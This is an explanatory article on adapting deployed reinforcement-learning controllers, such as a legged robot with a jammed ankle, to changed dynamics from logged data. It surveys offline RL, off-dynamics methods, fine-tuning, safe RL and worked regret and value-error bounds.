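# Adapting deployed agents to changed dynamics using only logged data

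## What does it mean to adapt an agent from logs after its environment has changed?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that acts in some environment, learns by trial and error which actions earn a high numerical reward. Engineers use it to train controllers for walking robots, robot arms and other machines that make a series of decisions. Training normally stops before the agent is deployed, and a fixed rule then picks its actions. That rule fits the environment the agent was trained in, but if a motor later weakens or a customer attaches a heavier load, the same action has a different effect.

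Adapting an agent from logs means using records of what it did before to find a better rule for choosing actions in the changed environment, without running new experiments. In many cases these records are the only data available. The agent could practise again under the new conditions, but that means trying actions that may go wrong, and they go wrong more often on a damaged machine.

### A robot with a stiff ankle

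*Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (Gravina, Rossini and colleagues, 2026) describes a 68 kg four-legged robot that has to walk at whatever velocity its operator commands. Fifty times a second, its controller receives inputs including the body's turning rate, the direction of gravity, the joint angles, the positions of the feet and the commanded velocity, and sends back a target angle for every joint. During training, the robot earns reward for matching the commanded velocity and receives small penalties for wasted energy, jerky motion and sliding feet.

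Broken gears or a jammed transmission can take away much of a joint's range. According to Gravina and colleagues, researchers on legged robots mostly study two faults, lost joint range and loss of motor power. In *ODRL*, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2024) simulated the first as part of a set of test tasks for agents whose environment has changed. The ankle of their four-legged "ant" normally turns between 30 and 70 degrees, and the fault reduces that range without changing how the robot looks. The easy version stops the ankle at 62 degrees, the medium version at 50 and the hard version at 38, which leaves 80, 50 and 20 per cent of its range.

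Such a task is usually modeled as a Markov decision process, or MDP, which *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) writes as a tuple (S, A, P, R, ρ₀, γ). S is the set of states, here the robot's possible postures and velocities, and A is the set of actions, here the joint targets. The dynamics, P(s′|s,a), give the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s. R(s,a) is the reward, ρ₀ is the distribution of starting states, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

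A policy π(a|s) is a rule that assigns a probability to each action in each state. Control engineers call the same thing a feedback controller, as Schoellig, Müller and colleagues note in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026). The return is the discounted sum of rewards over an episode, and a good policy is one with a high expected return:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

With γ = 0.99, the setting that Lyu and colleagues use, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one. Two further quantities break the return down by situation. The value V(s) is the return to expect from state s onward under the policy, and Q(s,a) is the return to expect after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Q obeys a consistency condition, the Bellman equation:

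Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ E[ Q(s′,a′) ], with s′ drawn from P(·|s,a) and a′ from π(·|s′)

Many algorithms in this field train a neural network to satisfy the equation as closely as possible on recorded data. Besides the reward, the right-hand side depends on the next state s′, which comes from the dynamics, and the next action a′, which comes from the policy. Either can introduce errors when learning from logs, and the remedies differ.

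A logged transition has the form (s, a, r, s′). Suppose a robot has one front foot in the air and that leg's ankle at 49 degrees (s). The controller commands 60 degrees (a), the step earns some reward (r), and a fiftieth of a second later the ankle is at 52 degrees (s′). Then the ankle jams and can't move past 50 degrees. The same command from the same posture now moves it only to 50, so the foot comes down short and the body tips. The logged transition is still an accurate record of the robot before the jam, but it is wrong as a prediction for the robot now.

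Whether this counts as a change in the dynamics depends on what the state includes. If s included the angle at which the ankle stops, a change in that angle would be a change in the state, and P would stay the same. Robots seldom have a sensor for this angle, so the agent faces what looks like a new P. Treating the angle as a hidden part of the state is still useful, because it suggests estimating the angle from recent behaviour.

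### Learning from recordings when nothing has changed

Offline reinforcement learning (offline RL) is the problem of finding a good policy from a fixed set of logged transitions with no further interaction. The policy that produced the logs is called the behaviour policy. It may be unknown, and it could be a human operator, an older controller or a mixture of several policies. A typical research dataset holds about a million steps. To build the "medium" datasets for their walking tasks, Fu and colleagues partly trained a policy and then recorded a million steps of its mediocre behaviour.

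Any algorithm that can learn from another policy's data could in principle adapt an agent from logs if we fill its memory with them and switch off data collection. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) explains why this so often fails. Training fits the Q network only to state–action pairs in the logs, but the right-hand side of the Bellman equation needs the value of a′, the action the *new* policy would take in the next state. The network outputs a value for a′ even if the logs contain no example of that action in that state.

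Suppose that in some posture the logs contain only ankle targets between 35 and 50 degrees, all worth about 10, and that the network assigns 14 to a target of 68 degrees only because of how its curve continues beyond the data. The policy is trained to pick high-valued actions, so it picks 68. The 14 then enters the training targets for earlier states, and the error spreads backward. An agent that could act would try 68 degrees and stumble, which would lower the estimate, but offline training provides no such correction. This is called extrapolation error, and it tends toward overestimation because the policy is trained to pick the actions with the highest estimates, including those that are high by mistake.

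In a 2019 experiment that Levine and colleagues reproduce, Aviral Kumar and colleagues showed the effect by training a standard online algorithm only on logs from HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The policy's true return rose at first, then fell sharply as training continued. Larger datasets did not generally prevent the fall, so ordinary overfitting does not explain it. Fu and colleagues point out that Q-values can also diverge when the logs come from an expert, whose data are narrow. Logs from a policy that acts uniformly at random can be much easier to learn from, since no action is missing from them.

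Once the new policy is running, it may also reach states unlike those in the logs. Levine and colleagues cite a bound for a learner that is given the best action for every logged state, which is far more than real logs provide. If the learner errs with probability ε on states like those in the data, the best available bound on its mistakes over H steps grows as εH², because one mistake can lead to an unfamiliar state where another is more likely. If the learner can also collect states under its own policy, the bound grows as εH. With ε at 0.001 and H at 1,000, the second bound is about one mistake, while the first allows a mistake at every step.

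Offline RL can still work despite these problems. Levine and colleagues mention a robot arm that learned to grasp objects from about 500,000 logged attempts, although further practice improved it considerably. Most algorithms now in use include some way to limit reliance on whatever the logs do not cover.

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) does this in the training loss. To the usual Bellman error it adds the term

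β ( E[ Q(s,ã) ] − E[ Q(s,a) ] ), with ã from the current policy and a from the logs

The term is large when the value is inflated for an action that the policy is likely to take but that isn't in the logs, so training lowers that value. The coefficient β controls how strongly it does so, and Lyu and colleagues mostly set it to 10.

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) avoids evaluating actions that aren't in the log. It fits V(s) to the Q-values of logged actions with an asymmetric squared error. At the common setting τ = 0.7, the squared error has weight 0.7 when the logged action's Q-value is above V(s) and 0.3 when it is below. V(s) therefore settles above the average of these Q-values, towards the higher ones. The target for Q becomes r + γV(s′), which doesn't depend on a next action a′. The policy then imitates the logged actions, with exponentially more weight on those whose Q-values exceed V(s).

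A third approach fits a model of the dynamics to the logs and trains the policy in that model. Since the model is unreliable away from its data, the algorithm subtracts a penalty from the reward wherever the model is uncertain, for instance where several separately trained copies give different predictions. Training then favours policies that stay in regions the model has learned well.

None of the three comes with a general guarantee about how the running system will behave. In their comparison of method families, Schoellig and colleagues list the closed-loop guarantees (stability, respect for safety limits) of model-free reinforcement learning, including offline methods, as "none intrinsic". Methods that learn a model can have guarantees, but these come from added components such as safety filters.

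### A change in the dynamics is a different problem

All three remedies guard against actions or regions that the logs do not cover, but the stiff ankle causes trouble on actions that the logs cover very well. The healthy robot commanded its ankle to move to 60 degrees thousands of times, so the old logs strongly support that command. However, the next state s′ recorded after each command is wrong for the robot with the stiff ankle.

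Changed dynamics can cause errors even when the policy matches the data. If we estimate the deployed policy's value from its own old logs, there are no unlogged next actions a′. The estimate will be accurate for the healthy robot but may be badly wrong for the damaged one. If a command used to lead to a state worth 100 and now leads to one worth 20, each Bellman target for that command is about 79 points too high (0.99 × 80). Adding more old transitions would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

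Conservative offline methods can even hurt here. On old logs, CQL's extra term raises the values of logged actions, including the 60-degree command, and IQL imitates those actions. Both keep the policy close to behavior that suited a working ankle.

Won, Roozbehani and Dahleh give a rough measure of the loss in performance in *RIFT* (2026). They halved gravity for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and supplied about a million transitions from normal gravity and 5,000 from halved gravity. IQL alone, trained on the pooled data, reached a normalised score of 11.2, where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100. Their method, which uses the old data to generate extra transitions for the new environment and then runs IQL, reached 60.4. Both used the same learning algorithm, so most of the gap presumably comes from how each treats the old data.

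The distinction also matters for algorithms that keep learning. *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* (2025) addresses the problem that stored experience goes out of date when an environment changes and can then mislead learning. It proposes a score for how far a change in dynamics has moved the action values, excluding movement caused by improvements in the policy. Otherwise, an algorithm could treat an improvement in its own policy as a change in the environment.

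In practice both problems occur together. The old logs are plentiful, but some of the transitions they record no longer match the environment. Any new logs are accurate, but there are so few of them that most actions are missing, which makes extrapolation error as severe as before.

### What can change, and how

*In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) surveys agents that adapt through the recent experience they receive as input, with no further training. It classifies changes by what changes, how the change unfolds and how visible it is. This scheme works just as well for logs.

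The jammed ankle alters the dynamics. A joint sensor that has slipped by five degrees alters the observations, although the body moves as before. An operator who starts to care about battery life alters the rewards. If the rewards change, an engineer who knows the new rule can recompute r on every old line and keep the rest, as long as the logs hold the quantities the rule needs. If a sensor slips by a known amount, the engineer can shift the old readings to match. If the dynamics change, the engineer can't relabel the logs this way, because nobody knows which s′ would now follow each logged state and action.

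The categories overlap slightly. Lyu and colleagues define their problem so that the old and new environments differ only in transition probabilities. Won and colleagues also let expected rewards differ. This is reasonable because, if the reward depends on how far the robot actually moved, the same command yields a lower reward under an unchanged scoring rule once the ankle sticks.

Run and Ding also list a change of behaviour policy as a source of differences in the logs, separate from a change in dynamics. If technicians installed a new controller in March, the April logs look different even though the robot is the same. Anyone searching logs for signs of wear has to rule out a controller change first.

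As for how a change unfolds, four patterns recur in the literature:

- **One abrupt change.** A gear breaks. A single date divides the logs into valid and suspect, if anyone can find the date.
- **Slow drift.** A bearing wears. There is no clean dividing line, and last month's logs are slightly wrong while last year's are very wrong.
- **A new value each episode.** A delivery robot carries a different load on every trip. Each episode is consistent within itself, and the agent has to work out early on which load it has.
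- **Recurring modes.** The floor is wet on some days and dry on others. Old logs go out of date and later become valid again, so throwing them away is a mistake.

A method that suits one pattern of change can fail on another. Run and Ding observe that a policy using only recent experience can do very well under one-way drift, while one that keeps all its experience can do very well when old modes return. They note that neither result proves the agent can tell which evidence still holds.

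Changes vary just as widely in how visible they are. Sometimes a technician knows about the fault and writes it down. At the other extreme, a failed component can leave the deployed policy's trajectories statistically identical to normal ones. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (2026) focuses on this case. For example, if a robot's gait never bends the ankle past 45 degrees, its logs will look ordinary even after a fault stops the joint from bending past 50.

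### Five information situations

What an engineer can do depends less on the type of fault than on which records exist. Five situations cover most of the research.

| Situation | What the engineers have | In the case of the ankle |
|---|---|---|
| A few post-change logs | Many transitions from before the change, a small number from after it | Hours of healthy walking, a minute or two with the jammed joint |
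| Logs from several past dynamics | Records from a range of conditions, none certain to match the present one | Data from forty robots with ankles in varying repair, and a forty-first in unknown repair |
| Time-ordered logs with a pattern | Dated records across which the dynamics move in a regular way | Two years in which the joint loses about a degree a month |
| Pre-change logs only | Nothing from the changed environment | Healthy walking, and a warning that this part tends to jam |
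| A deployment stream without rewards | A trained policy, and the observations and actions it produces at work | The limping robot on its rounds, with nobody scoring its steps |

Research on the first of these goals is called off-dynamics, or cross-domain, offline RL, and it usually combines a large set of old logs with very little new data. Won and colleagues work with about a million old transitions and 5,000 new ones. For the robot described above, which makes fifty decisions a second, that is about five and a half hours of healthy walking and a hundred seconds of limping. Lyu and colleagues deliberately chose 5,000 for their walking tasks, because with plenty of new data an ordinary offline algorithm could learn from that data alone and might not need the old logs. Researchers assume that the task has stayed the same and that much of the old experience still applies in some situations.

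Adapting from logs of several past dynamics assumes that the present condition resembles one in the logs, or lies between two of them, and that a few seconds of recent behaviour are enough to identify it. Using time-ordered logs to prepare for future changes requires the stronger assumption that the pattern of change will continue. If it does, engineers can prepare a policy in advance for the ankle's condition next month. *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025) combines prediction with offline learning for this reason.

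Logs recorded before the change contain no evidence about it, so any assumption about the new dynamics has to come from outside the data. Someone must specify a set of dynamics that seem possible, called an uncertainty set, and look for a policy that performs acceptably across all of them. Widening the set tends to make the policy overly cautious, but a narrow set may leave out the fault that actually occurs.

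A deployment stream has no rewards, and often they could not be computed on the robot even though the reward function is known. The reward that Gravina and colleagues use in training depends on the body's true velocity, the motor torques and which feet touch the ground. Their simulator supplies all of these, but the paper classes them as privileged information, which the controller on the real robot does not receive. That controller can still compare the ankle angle it commanded with the angle it got, and anything it learns about the fault has to come from signals of that kind.

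## Why can online and continual learning not simply be used?

Continual reinforcement learning, gradient-based meta-learning and offline-to-online fine-tuning all continue training after deployment, and can adapt an agent to changed dynamics, such as a jammed ankle, sometimes very well. However, they need new experience in the changed environment, usually with a reward for every step.

### What each method consumes

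*Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) uses an earlier definition of continual reinforcement learning as dealing with problems in which "the best agents never stop learning". Its toy example is the Rusting Pendulum, in which an agent has to swing a hinged rod upright while friction in the hinge grows. One agent learned throughout a single run of 250,000 steps, and every 30,000 steps the researchers copied its policy and ran the copy without further updates. The copies got worse as the hinge stiffened because they had never learned the larger torques that the rod now needed, while the learning agent stayed close to its best. However, the learning agent received a reward at every step, and dropping the simulated rod caused no damage.

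*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (Balloch, 2024) measures how much interaction an agent needs to adapt online. Its "adaptive efficiency" is the number of steps an agent takes after a change until its performance settles again. In one test world, a door that used to open with a yellow key suddenly opens only with a blue one. The agent can only discover this by trying the keys, so an agent that is not allowed to try them will never find out.

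Gradient-based meta-learning tries to keep the number of trials small. The best-known method, model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), trains on many environments and looks for network weights θ from which a few updates are enough to do well in any of them. In a new environment it then applies an update of the form

θ′ = θ − α ∇L_new(θ)

where α is a step size and L_new is the loss in the new environment. Nakhaei, Scannell and Pajarinen (2024), in *Residual Learning and Context Encoding for Adaptive Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, summarise this as adaptation "within several updates". In reinforcement learning, the agent normally estimates L_new by running episodes in the new environment and collecting their rewards. It needs fewer trials than an agent starting from nothing, but it can't do without them.

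Offline-to-online fine-tuning starts from a policy trained on logs and improves it with a fixed budget of interaction. According to Nakhaei and colleagues, these methods generally assume that the dynamics stay the same between the two stages. Their method drops this assumption. They scaled the masses and joint damping of simulated robots by factors between 0.75 and 1.25 at the start of each episode, and gave the agent 250,000 online steps to adapt.

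*ANCHOR* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2026) allows a larger budget of 400,000 steps, and *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) allows a million. For a robot that makes fifty decisions a second, the three budgets amount to about 83 minutes, two and a quarter hours, and five and a half hours of practice. The post-change logs in off-dynamics offline RL often cover only 100 seconds.

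Online interaction does improve performance substantially. Bozkurt and colleagues pretrained 16 candidate policies for each of their simulated environments and scored them on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and the best policy that fine-tuning could have produced gets 100. A pretrained policy picked at random averaged 16.3. Using the whole interaction budget to fine-tune one such policy raised the average to 64.3, and shifting the budget between candidates according to their forecast progress raised it to 82.3. Part of the gain reflects weak starting points, since the pretrained policies for the one-legged Hopper did no better than random actions. Testing also took up 1,000 of every 5,000 transitions, leaving 4,000 for training.

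### The early fall in performance

Fine-tuning often makes an agent worse before it makes it better. Cho and colleagues studied this on six simulated tasks: two in a kitchen, two in which a four-legged robot crosses a maze, and two with a robotic hand. They pretrained each agent on logs, then let it practise for 400,000 steps, and repeated every run with five random seeds. They measured the drop as the success rate at the start of practice minus the lowest success rate in the first 100,000 steps.

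Success often dropped sharply once training stopped using the old logs. Neither more updates per step nor a warm-up period, in which the old policy collected data before any updates, reliably prevented the drop. These agents continued training in the same environment that had produced their logs, so the drop can occur even when the dynamics have not changed.

A change in the environment can also alter which pretrained policy is the best starting point. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares policies pretrained on the same logs with different degrees of caution. The most cautious policy, which kept to situations that a learned model of the environment could predict with confidence, was the best starting point when the task stayed the same. But when the researchers altered the dynamics and rewards, the best was the least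 cautious, which simply pursued the highest predicted return. An engineer who doesn't know how much has changed can't tell in advance which policy to choose.

Cho and colleagues looked for the drop in performance over 100,000 steps, which would take about 33 minutes at fifty steps a second. Poor performance during that time hardly matters in a simulator, but it could damage a 68 kg robot that is already limping.

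Researchers disagree about the cause of the fall. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces failed fine-tuning to value estimates that diverge, with rapidly growing Bellman errors on the old data. Cho and colleagues tested a remedy that this explanation suggests, a penalty on changes to the value network. The network changed more slowly, yet success still collapsed. They do not rule out unstable values as a contributing factor, but they had more success by restraining the policy. Their method trains it to maximise

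E[ Q(s,a) ] − β D( π ‖ π_old )

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new policy's action probabilities are from the old policy's. The weight β shrinks steadily to zero, so the policy starts close to the old one and gradually gains freedom. This reduced the early collapse substantially.

Keeping the new policy close to the old one would probably help less after a change in dynamics. Cho and colleagues found that this restraint is most useful when the old policy contains behaviour worth keeping. In their analysis, the return lost by staying close to the old policy for T steps includes a term T·Δ, where Δ is the gap in return between the best policy and the old one. A jammed ankle widens that gap. Replaying old logs also steadied their agents, but the next states in those logs are wrong after the jam.

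### Why practice may be out of the question

Even rare accidents add up over a training run. Suppose an agent needs 100,000 exploratory steps and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm. The expected number of harmful events is

100,000 × 1/10,000 = 10

If the steps are independent, the chance of a run without harm is about e⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 22,000. To raise that chance to 95 per cent, the risk per step would have to be about 1 in 2 million. Few engineers could vouch for a risk that low on a machine that has just changed in an unknown way.

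Online learning can be impossible as well as dangerous, because sometimes nobody can interact with the changed environment. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) uses a Mars rover as its motivating example. Engineers can train the controller beforehand in conditions that approximate Mars, but the terrain, the weather and the wear on the rover's parts will differ. Whatever the budget, they cannot train it on the real terrain before the rover arrives.

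In other cases practice is possible and reasonably safe, but slow. *Never Stop Learning* (Julian, Swanson and colleagues, 2020) used a real robot arm that made about 100 grasp attempts an hour. Its original training had used 580,000 logged attempts. At that pace, a single arm would need 5,800 hours, or about eight months without a break, to repeat them.

Finally, the agent may be free to act but have no way to measure how well it did. Behdin and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner. A factory can fit instruments that score everything the robot does, but in a home the feedback is "sporadic at best". The walking robot described earlier has the same problem, because its training reward used quantities that only the simulator could supply.

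These obstacles need different remedies. A faster learning algorithm would shorten eight months of grasping, but it would not provide the rewards that a vacuum cleaner cannot measure. Better instruments would provide those rewards, but a legged robot could still fall while collecting data.

### The argument for learning after deployment

Behdin and colleagues know about most of these obstacles but still argue, in their June 2026 position paper, that deployed agents should normally keep learning. They base their case on what they call measurable deployment, in which the agent has too little capacity, time or data to find the best policy in advance but still has a trustworthy reward signal once deployed. Under those conditions, they argue, an agent with a fixed policy performs worse than it could if it kept learning.

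Cursor Tab is a commercial system that suggests edits to programmers and handles over 400 million requests a day. Its reward depends on how users respond to the suggestions, and its developers release an updated model after every 1.5 to 2 hours of data collection. An update trained this way made 21 per cent fewer suggestions and had a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate.

In 2021, the ride-hailing company Lyft introduced a system that matches drivers with riders and updates its estimates from the outcomes as they arrive. The system brought in more than $30 million in additional revenue a year. Before the global rollout, Lyft alternated between the old and new policies in live operation to check safety and performance.

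These successes came under unusually favorable conditions. Cursor Tab handles 400 million requests a day, or 5,000 in a little over a second. The walking tasks in off-dynamics research provide 5,000 transitions from the changed environment in total. A bad suggestion distracts a programmer only briefly, and users supply feedback simply by working.

The condition of measurable deployment excludes several kinds of system. One is a system whose designers can find the best policy in advance, such as the checkers program that has solved the game. Another is any agent without rewards, for which the paper acknowledges "there is nothing to learn from". That slightly overstates the point, since an agent can still learn about its dynamics from its observations, and some methods for correcting a frozen policy depend on this. The condition also excludes agents with unreliable reward signals. A degrading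 sensor may report misleading values, and an agent that learns from them will learn the wrong thing. This matters a good deal for worn machines, because the wear may affect the sensors as well as the joints.

The definition does not consider the harm a mistake could cause. Behdin and colleagues treat safety as a separate objection, and they answer that fixed policies are not a safe alternative because they "either degrade unsafely or require human intervention". They are right about unsafe degradation, since a robot that keeps walking as if its ankle still worked is also dangerous. That is a reason not to leave the old policy in place, but it does not show that trial and error on the damaged machine is safer than a replacement policy trained from logs.

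### Can safety constraints make practice acceptable?

Safe reinforcement learning gives each action a cost C(s,a) as well as a reward, and requires the policy to keep its expected total cost below a limit. If an agent could stay below this limit while adapting to a change, much of the objection to online learning would disappear.

Coursey and colleagues tested current algorithms in simulation. In two of their benchmarks, a robot loses or regains legs every million steps and must stay under a speed limit. In a third, a robot arm must turn off a faucet, push a button and close a drawer without tipping a coffee mug in its way. The cost is the mug's tilt in degrees. This benchmark changes the arm's task every two million steps, so it resembles a worn joint less closely than the other two do.

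The comparison included PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores costs, and CPO, which builds the cost limit into every policy update. The researchers also proposed a method of their own, Safe EWC, which subtracts five times the cost from the reward and adds a penalty to the training loss:

(λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is the value of a network weight after an earlier task, Fᵢ estimates how much that weight mattered for that task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty discourages changes to weights that earlier skills depend on.

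On the two-legged runner, PPO had an average total cost of 7,368, CPO 496 and Safe EWC 393. The savings came with lower rewards, 1,536 for CPO and 1,631 for Safe EWC against 2,079 for PPO. Constraints therefore reduced violations by more than nine-tenths, which is a substantial achievement. Results on the mug benchmark were much less encouraging:

| Algorithm | Tasks completed | Average total cost |
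|---|---|---|
| PPO | 89% | 112,210 |
| CPO | 85% | 68,818 |
| Safe EWC | 14% | 25,014 |
| CPPO-PID (a constrained form of PPO) | 1% | 18,057 |

The costs varied enormously between runs and tasks, and for PPO the standard deviation was more than twice the mean, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, the algorithms that tipped the mug least clearly did hardly any work, while CPO did the work but incurred considerable costs.

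The timing of the violations is more worrying for adaptation. In the training runs that Coursey and colleagues plotted, violations rose when the conditions changed, although the safety limits stayed the same. CPO's violations rose sharply when the arm moved from the faucet to the button, and again when that task returned. Safe EWC avoided the jump on this benchmark but failed most of its tasks. An agent that has learned to respect a limit under one set of dynamics may break it under the next, when it has the least relevant experience.

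The tests also made the problem easier, because the researchers told the algorithms when each change occurred and required the limits to hold only on average. Coursey and colleagues say that many applications, such as rocket engine control, need limits that a controller never breaks, and they leave that problem open. Their agents also learned which actions were harmful by taking them. Constraints can lower the number of harmful events in the calculation above, perhaps from ten to one, but on this evidence they do not bring it near zero.

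### Deploying, logging and retraining in batches

An older practice lies between learning at every step and never learning. Engineers deploy a fixed policy, log what it does, retrain on the logs, test the result and deploy again. The policy doesn't change while the machine is running, so they can examine each version before it acts. Cursor Tab's two-hour cycle is a fast version of this. Behdin and colleagues accept that periodic retraining can count as continual learning, but object that people usually decide when and how to update, which limits the agent to what those people know. Where someone has to approve every new controller, that limit is partly intentional.

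Julian and colleagues ran single rounds of this cycle on their robot arm. The original policy succeeded on 86 per cent of attempts with a difficult set of objects. They then altered the robot's body, for example by moving the gripper 10 cm to one side, or its surroundings, for example by adding a bright halogen lamp that changed only the camera images. After each change, they let the original policy collect up to 800 new attempts. They then resumed training from the original network weights, drawing half of each batch from the old data and half from the new. This training needed no further interaction until the final test.

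| New grasp attempts | None | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success with the gripper moved | 43% | 73% | 50% | 60% | 56% | 91% | 98% |
| Success under harsh lighting | 32% | 23% | 16% | 52% | 44% | 58% | 63% |

With 800 attempts, about 0.14 per cent of the original data, the arm with the displaced gripper did better than the unaltered robot had at first. The same procedure starting from random network weights reached only 37 per cent, so what the network had learned before the change was still useful.

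The results in the middle of the table are less encouraging. Each figure comes from 50 or more test grasps and has a standard error of up to seven percentage points, so some of the variation is surely chance. Even so, the policy retrained on 50 grasps under harsh lighting succeeded half as often as the one it would have replaced. An automatic cycle that released every new version would have made the robot worse, and the researchers learned this by running the policy on the real arm.

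Collecting 800 new attempts at 100 an hour also takes a working day, and a policy with a 43 per cent success rate fails on about 456 of them. Batch retraining suits machines like this one because a dropped bottle does little harm and the researchers could score every attempt as a success or a failure. A walking robot with a damaged leg would have to collect its first batch using the unadapted policy, and its operators will want to keep that batch as small as they can.

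### Learning a sequence of logged tasks

Continual offline reinforcement learning trains agents on a series of logged datasets, one per task, without any interaction with the environment. The agents try to learn each new task without losing the earlier ones, which is hard. *Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Zuffer, Burke and Harandi, 2025) explains that training on the latest task alters network weights that earlier tasks depended on, so the agent can lose its earlier skills, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. Protecting those weights preserves the old skills but can make new ones harder to learn.

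In *Continual Task Learning through Adaptive Policy Self-Composition*, Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark for this problem, Offline Continual World. A simulated robot arm has to learn ten manipulation tasks in order, each from its own dataset. They define forgetting as the drop in success rate from just after training on a task to the end of the whole sequence, averaged over tasks.

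Plain fine-tuning from one dataset to the next had a forgetting score of 0.73 and finished with an average success rate of only 11 per cent. Replaying data from earlier tasks still left forgetting at 0.56. PackNet, which reserves separate weights for each task, had almost no forgetting and finished at 64 per cent. The better version of the proposed method, which also reuses parts of earlier policies, reached 69 per cent. Training on all ten tasks at once gave 75 per cent.

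These results are about remembering earlier tasks. Every task in the benchmark comes with a dataset recorded in that task, and the agent knows which task it is facing. For the jammed ankle, the equivalent would be a large set of logs from a robot already walking with the jam. Ordinary offline RL could then train a policy on those logs, and a continual method would also preserve the robot's ability to walk normally after a repair. This is useful when conditions recur, as with a floor that is wet on some days and dry on others. But a robot with 100 seconds of logged limping has not yet learned the new gait, and nearly all of its data were recorded while the ankle still bent.

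## What can logs reveal about dynamics that have changed?

Logs recorded before an environment changed cannot show how it responds now, and logs recorded afterward show this only for the actions they contain. An example with two actions demonstrates both limits and their consequences.

### Two routes

A delivery robot can reach a customer by route A or route B. Its old logs cover a great many trips on both, with a success rate of 0.9 on A and 0.7 on B. Then conditions change, and the engineers know only that one of three things has happened:

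| What happened | Success on A | Success on B | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A got worse | 0.3 | 0.7 | B |
| Only B got worse | 0.9 | 0.2 | A |
| Both got worse | 0.3 | 0.2 | A |

The old logs look the same in all three cases, because the robot recorded them before the change. Any method that uses only these logs therefore chooses A with the same probability p in every case. Its regret, the better route's success rate minus its own, is 0.4p if only A got worse, 0.7(1 − p) if only B got worse, and 0.1(1 − p) if both did.

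Always taking A, as the old logs recommend, risks a regret of 0.4, and always taking B risks 0.7. The safest mixture makes the two larger expressions equal:

0.4p = 0.7(1 − p), so p = 7/11 and the regret is 0.4 × 7/11 ≈ 0.25

In the worst case, the robot fails on about one trip in four that the better route would have completed. A billion more old trips would make the estimates of 0.9 and 0.7 more precise, but the regret would stay at 0.25.

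Even this figure depends on the engineers having narrowed the possibilities to three. If the new rates could be anything, A might now always fail and B always succeed, or the reverse. The robot's best option is then to toss a coin, which has a worst-case regret of 0.5. But if the engineers know that neither rate has moved by more than 0.05, A still succeeds at least 85 per cent of the time and B at most 75 per cent. The robot can then use the old logs to choose A, but only because of a limit that the engineers had to learn from another source.

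### What post-change logs add

Suppose the robot keeps taking A after the change and logs 100 trips. If about 90 succeed, only B got worse and A is still the right choice. If about 30 succeed, A got worse and B may have too. In that case, the safest mixture takes A with probability 0.2, which lowers the worst-case regret from 0.25 to 0.08. More trips on A can't lower it further.

Ten trips on B would be more useful than a thousand on A. B is the better route if it still succeeds 70 per cent of the time, but if it succeeds only 20 per cent of the time, A is better whether or not A has also got worse. A robot that chooses B when at least five of the ten trips succeed, and A otherwise, picks the wrong route less than 5 per cent of the time. Logs are enough if they distinguish the cases that call for different actions, even if they don't identify the new dynamics completely.

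Unfortunately, trips on B are the most likely to be missing, because a policy trained on the old logs prefers A. *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* (Zhang and Sinclair, 2026) gives a similar example in which the old policy always took the action that was best before the change. Its logs meet the common offline RL requirement that the data include the best policy's actions. After the change, a different action is best, and the logs contain no examples of it.

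The number of post-change logs needed for each action depends on how random the environment is. *DARA* (Liu, Zhang and Wang, 2022) analyses off-dynamics offline RL assuming deterministic dynamics, so a single transition shows exactly what an action does in a given state. The paper assumes this because a finite set of logs from a random environment never reproduces its probabilities exactly. Estimating one success rate to within five percentage points can take nearly 400 trials. At that rate, the 5,000 post-change transitions common in research would cover about a dozen state–action pairs, so a method for random environments has to generalise between similar situations.

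### How far wrong can an old value estimate be?

If the dynamics have changed only slightly, the old value estimates might still be good enough to use. A standard bound limits their error, but it loosens quickly as the planning horizon grows.

The bound measures the change by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new dynamics give to any set of next states. Let ε be the largest such distance over all states and actions. If rewards lie between 0 and R, every value lies between 0 and R/(1−γ). Let D be the largest gap in any state between a policy's old and new values. The immediate rewards are the same before and after the change, so they cancel:

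V_old(s) − V_new(s) = γ ( E_old[V_old(s′)] − E_new[V_new(s′)] )

Adding and subtracting E_new[V_old(s′)] splits the bracket into two parts:

- E_old[V_old(s′)] − E_new[V_old(s′)] averages the same values under two distributions, so it is at most εR/(1−γ).
- E_new[V_old(s′) − V_new(s′)] is an average of value gaps, so it is at most D.

Therefore D ≤ γεR/(1−γ) + γD, which rearranges to

D ≤ γεR/(1−γ)²

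*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits Kearns and Singh with the first proof of a bound of this kind, known as the simulation lemma. The bound grows with the square of 1/(1−γ), which is roughly the number of steps the agent looks ahead. One factor of 1/(1−γ) arises because a single wrong transition can make the agent lose all the remaining return, and the other because every step brings another chance of a wrong transition.

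With ε = 0.01 and R = 1, the bound is 0.9 at γ = 0.9, where the highest possible value is 10. At γ = 0.99, it is 99 out of a possible 100. The bound is therefore almost uninformative for a long task, even if an engineer knows that every transition probability is within one percentage point of its old value.

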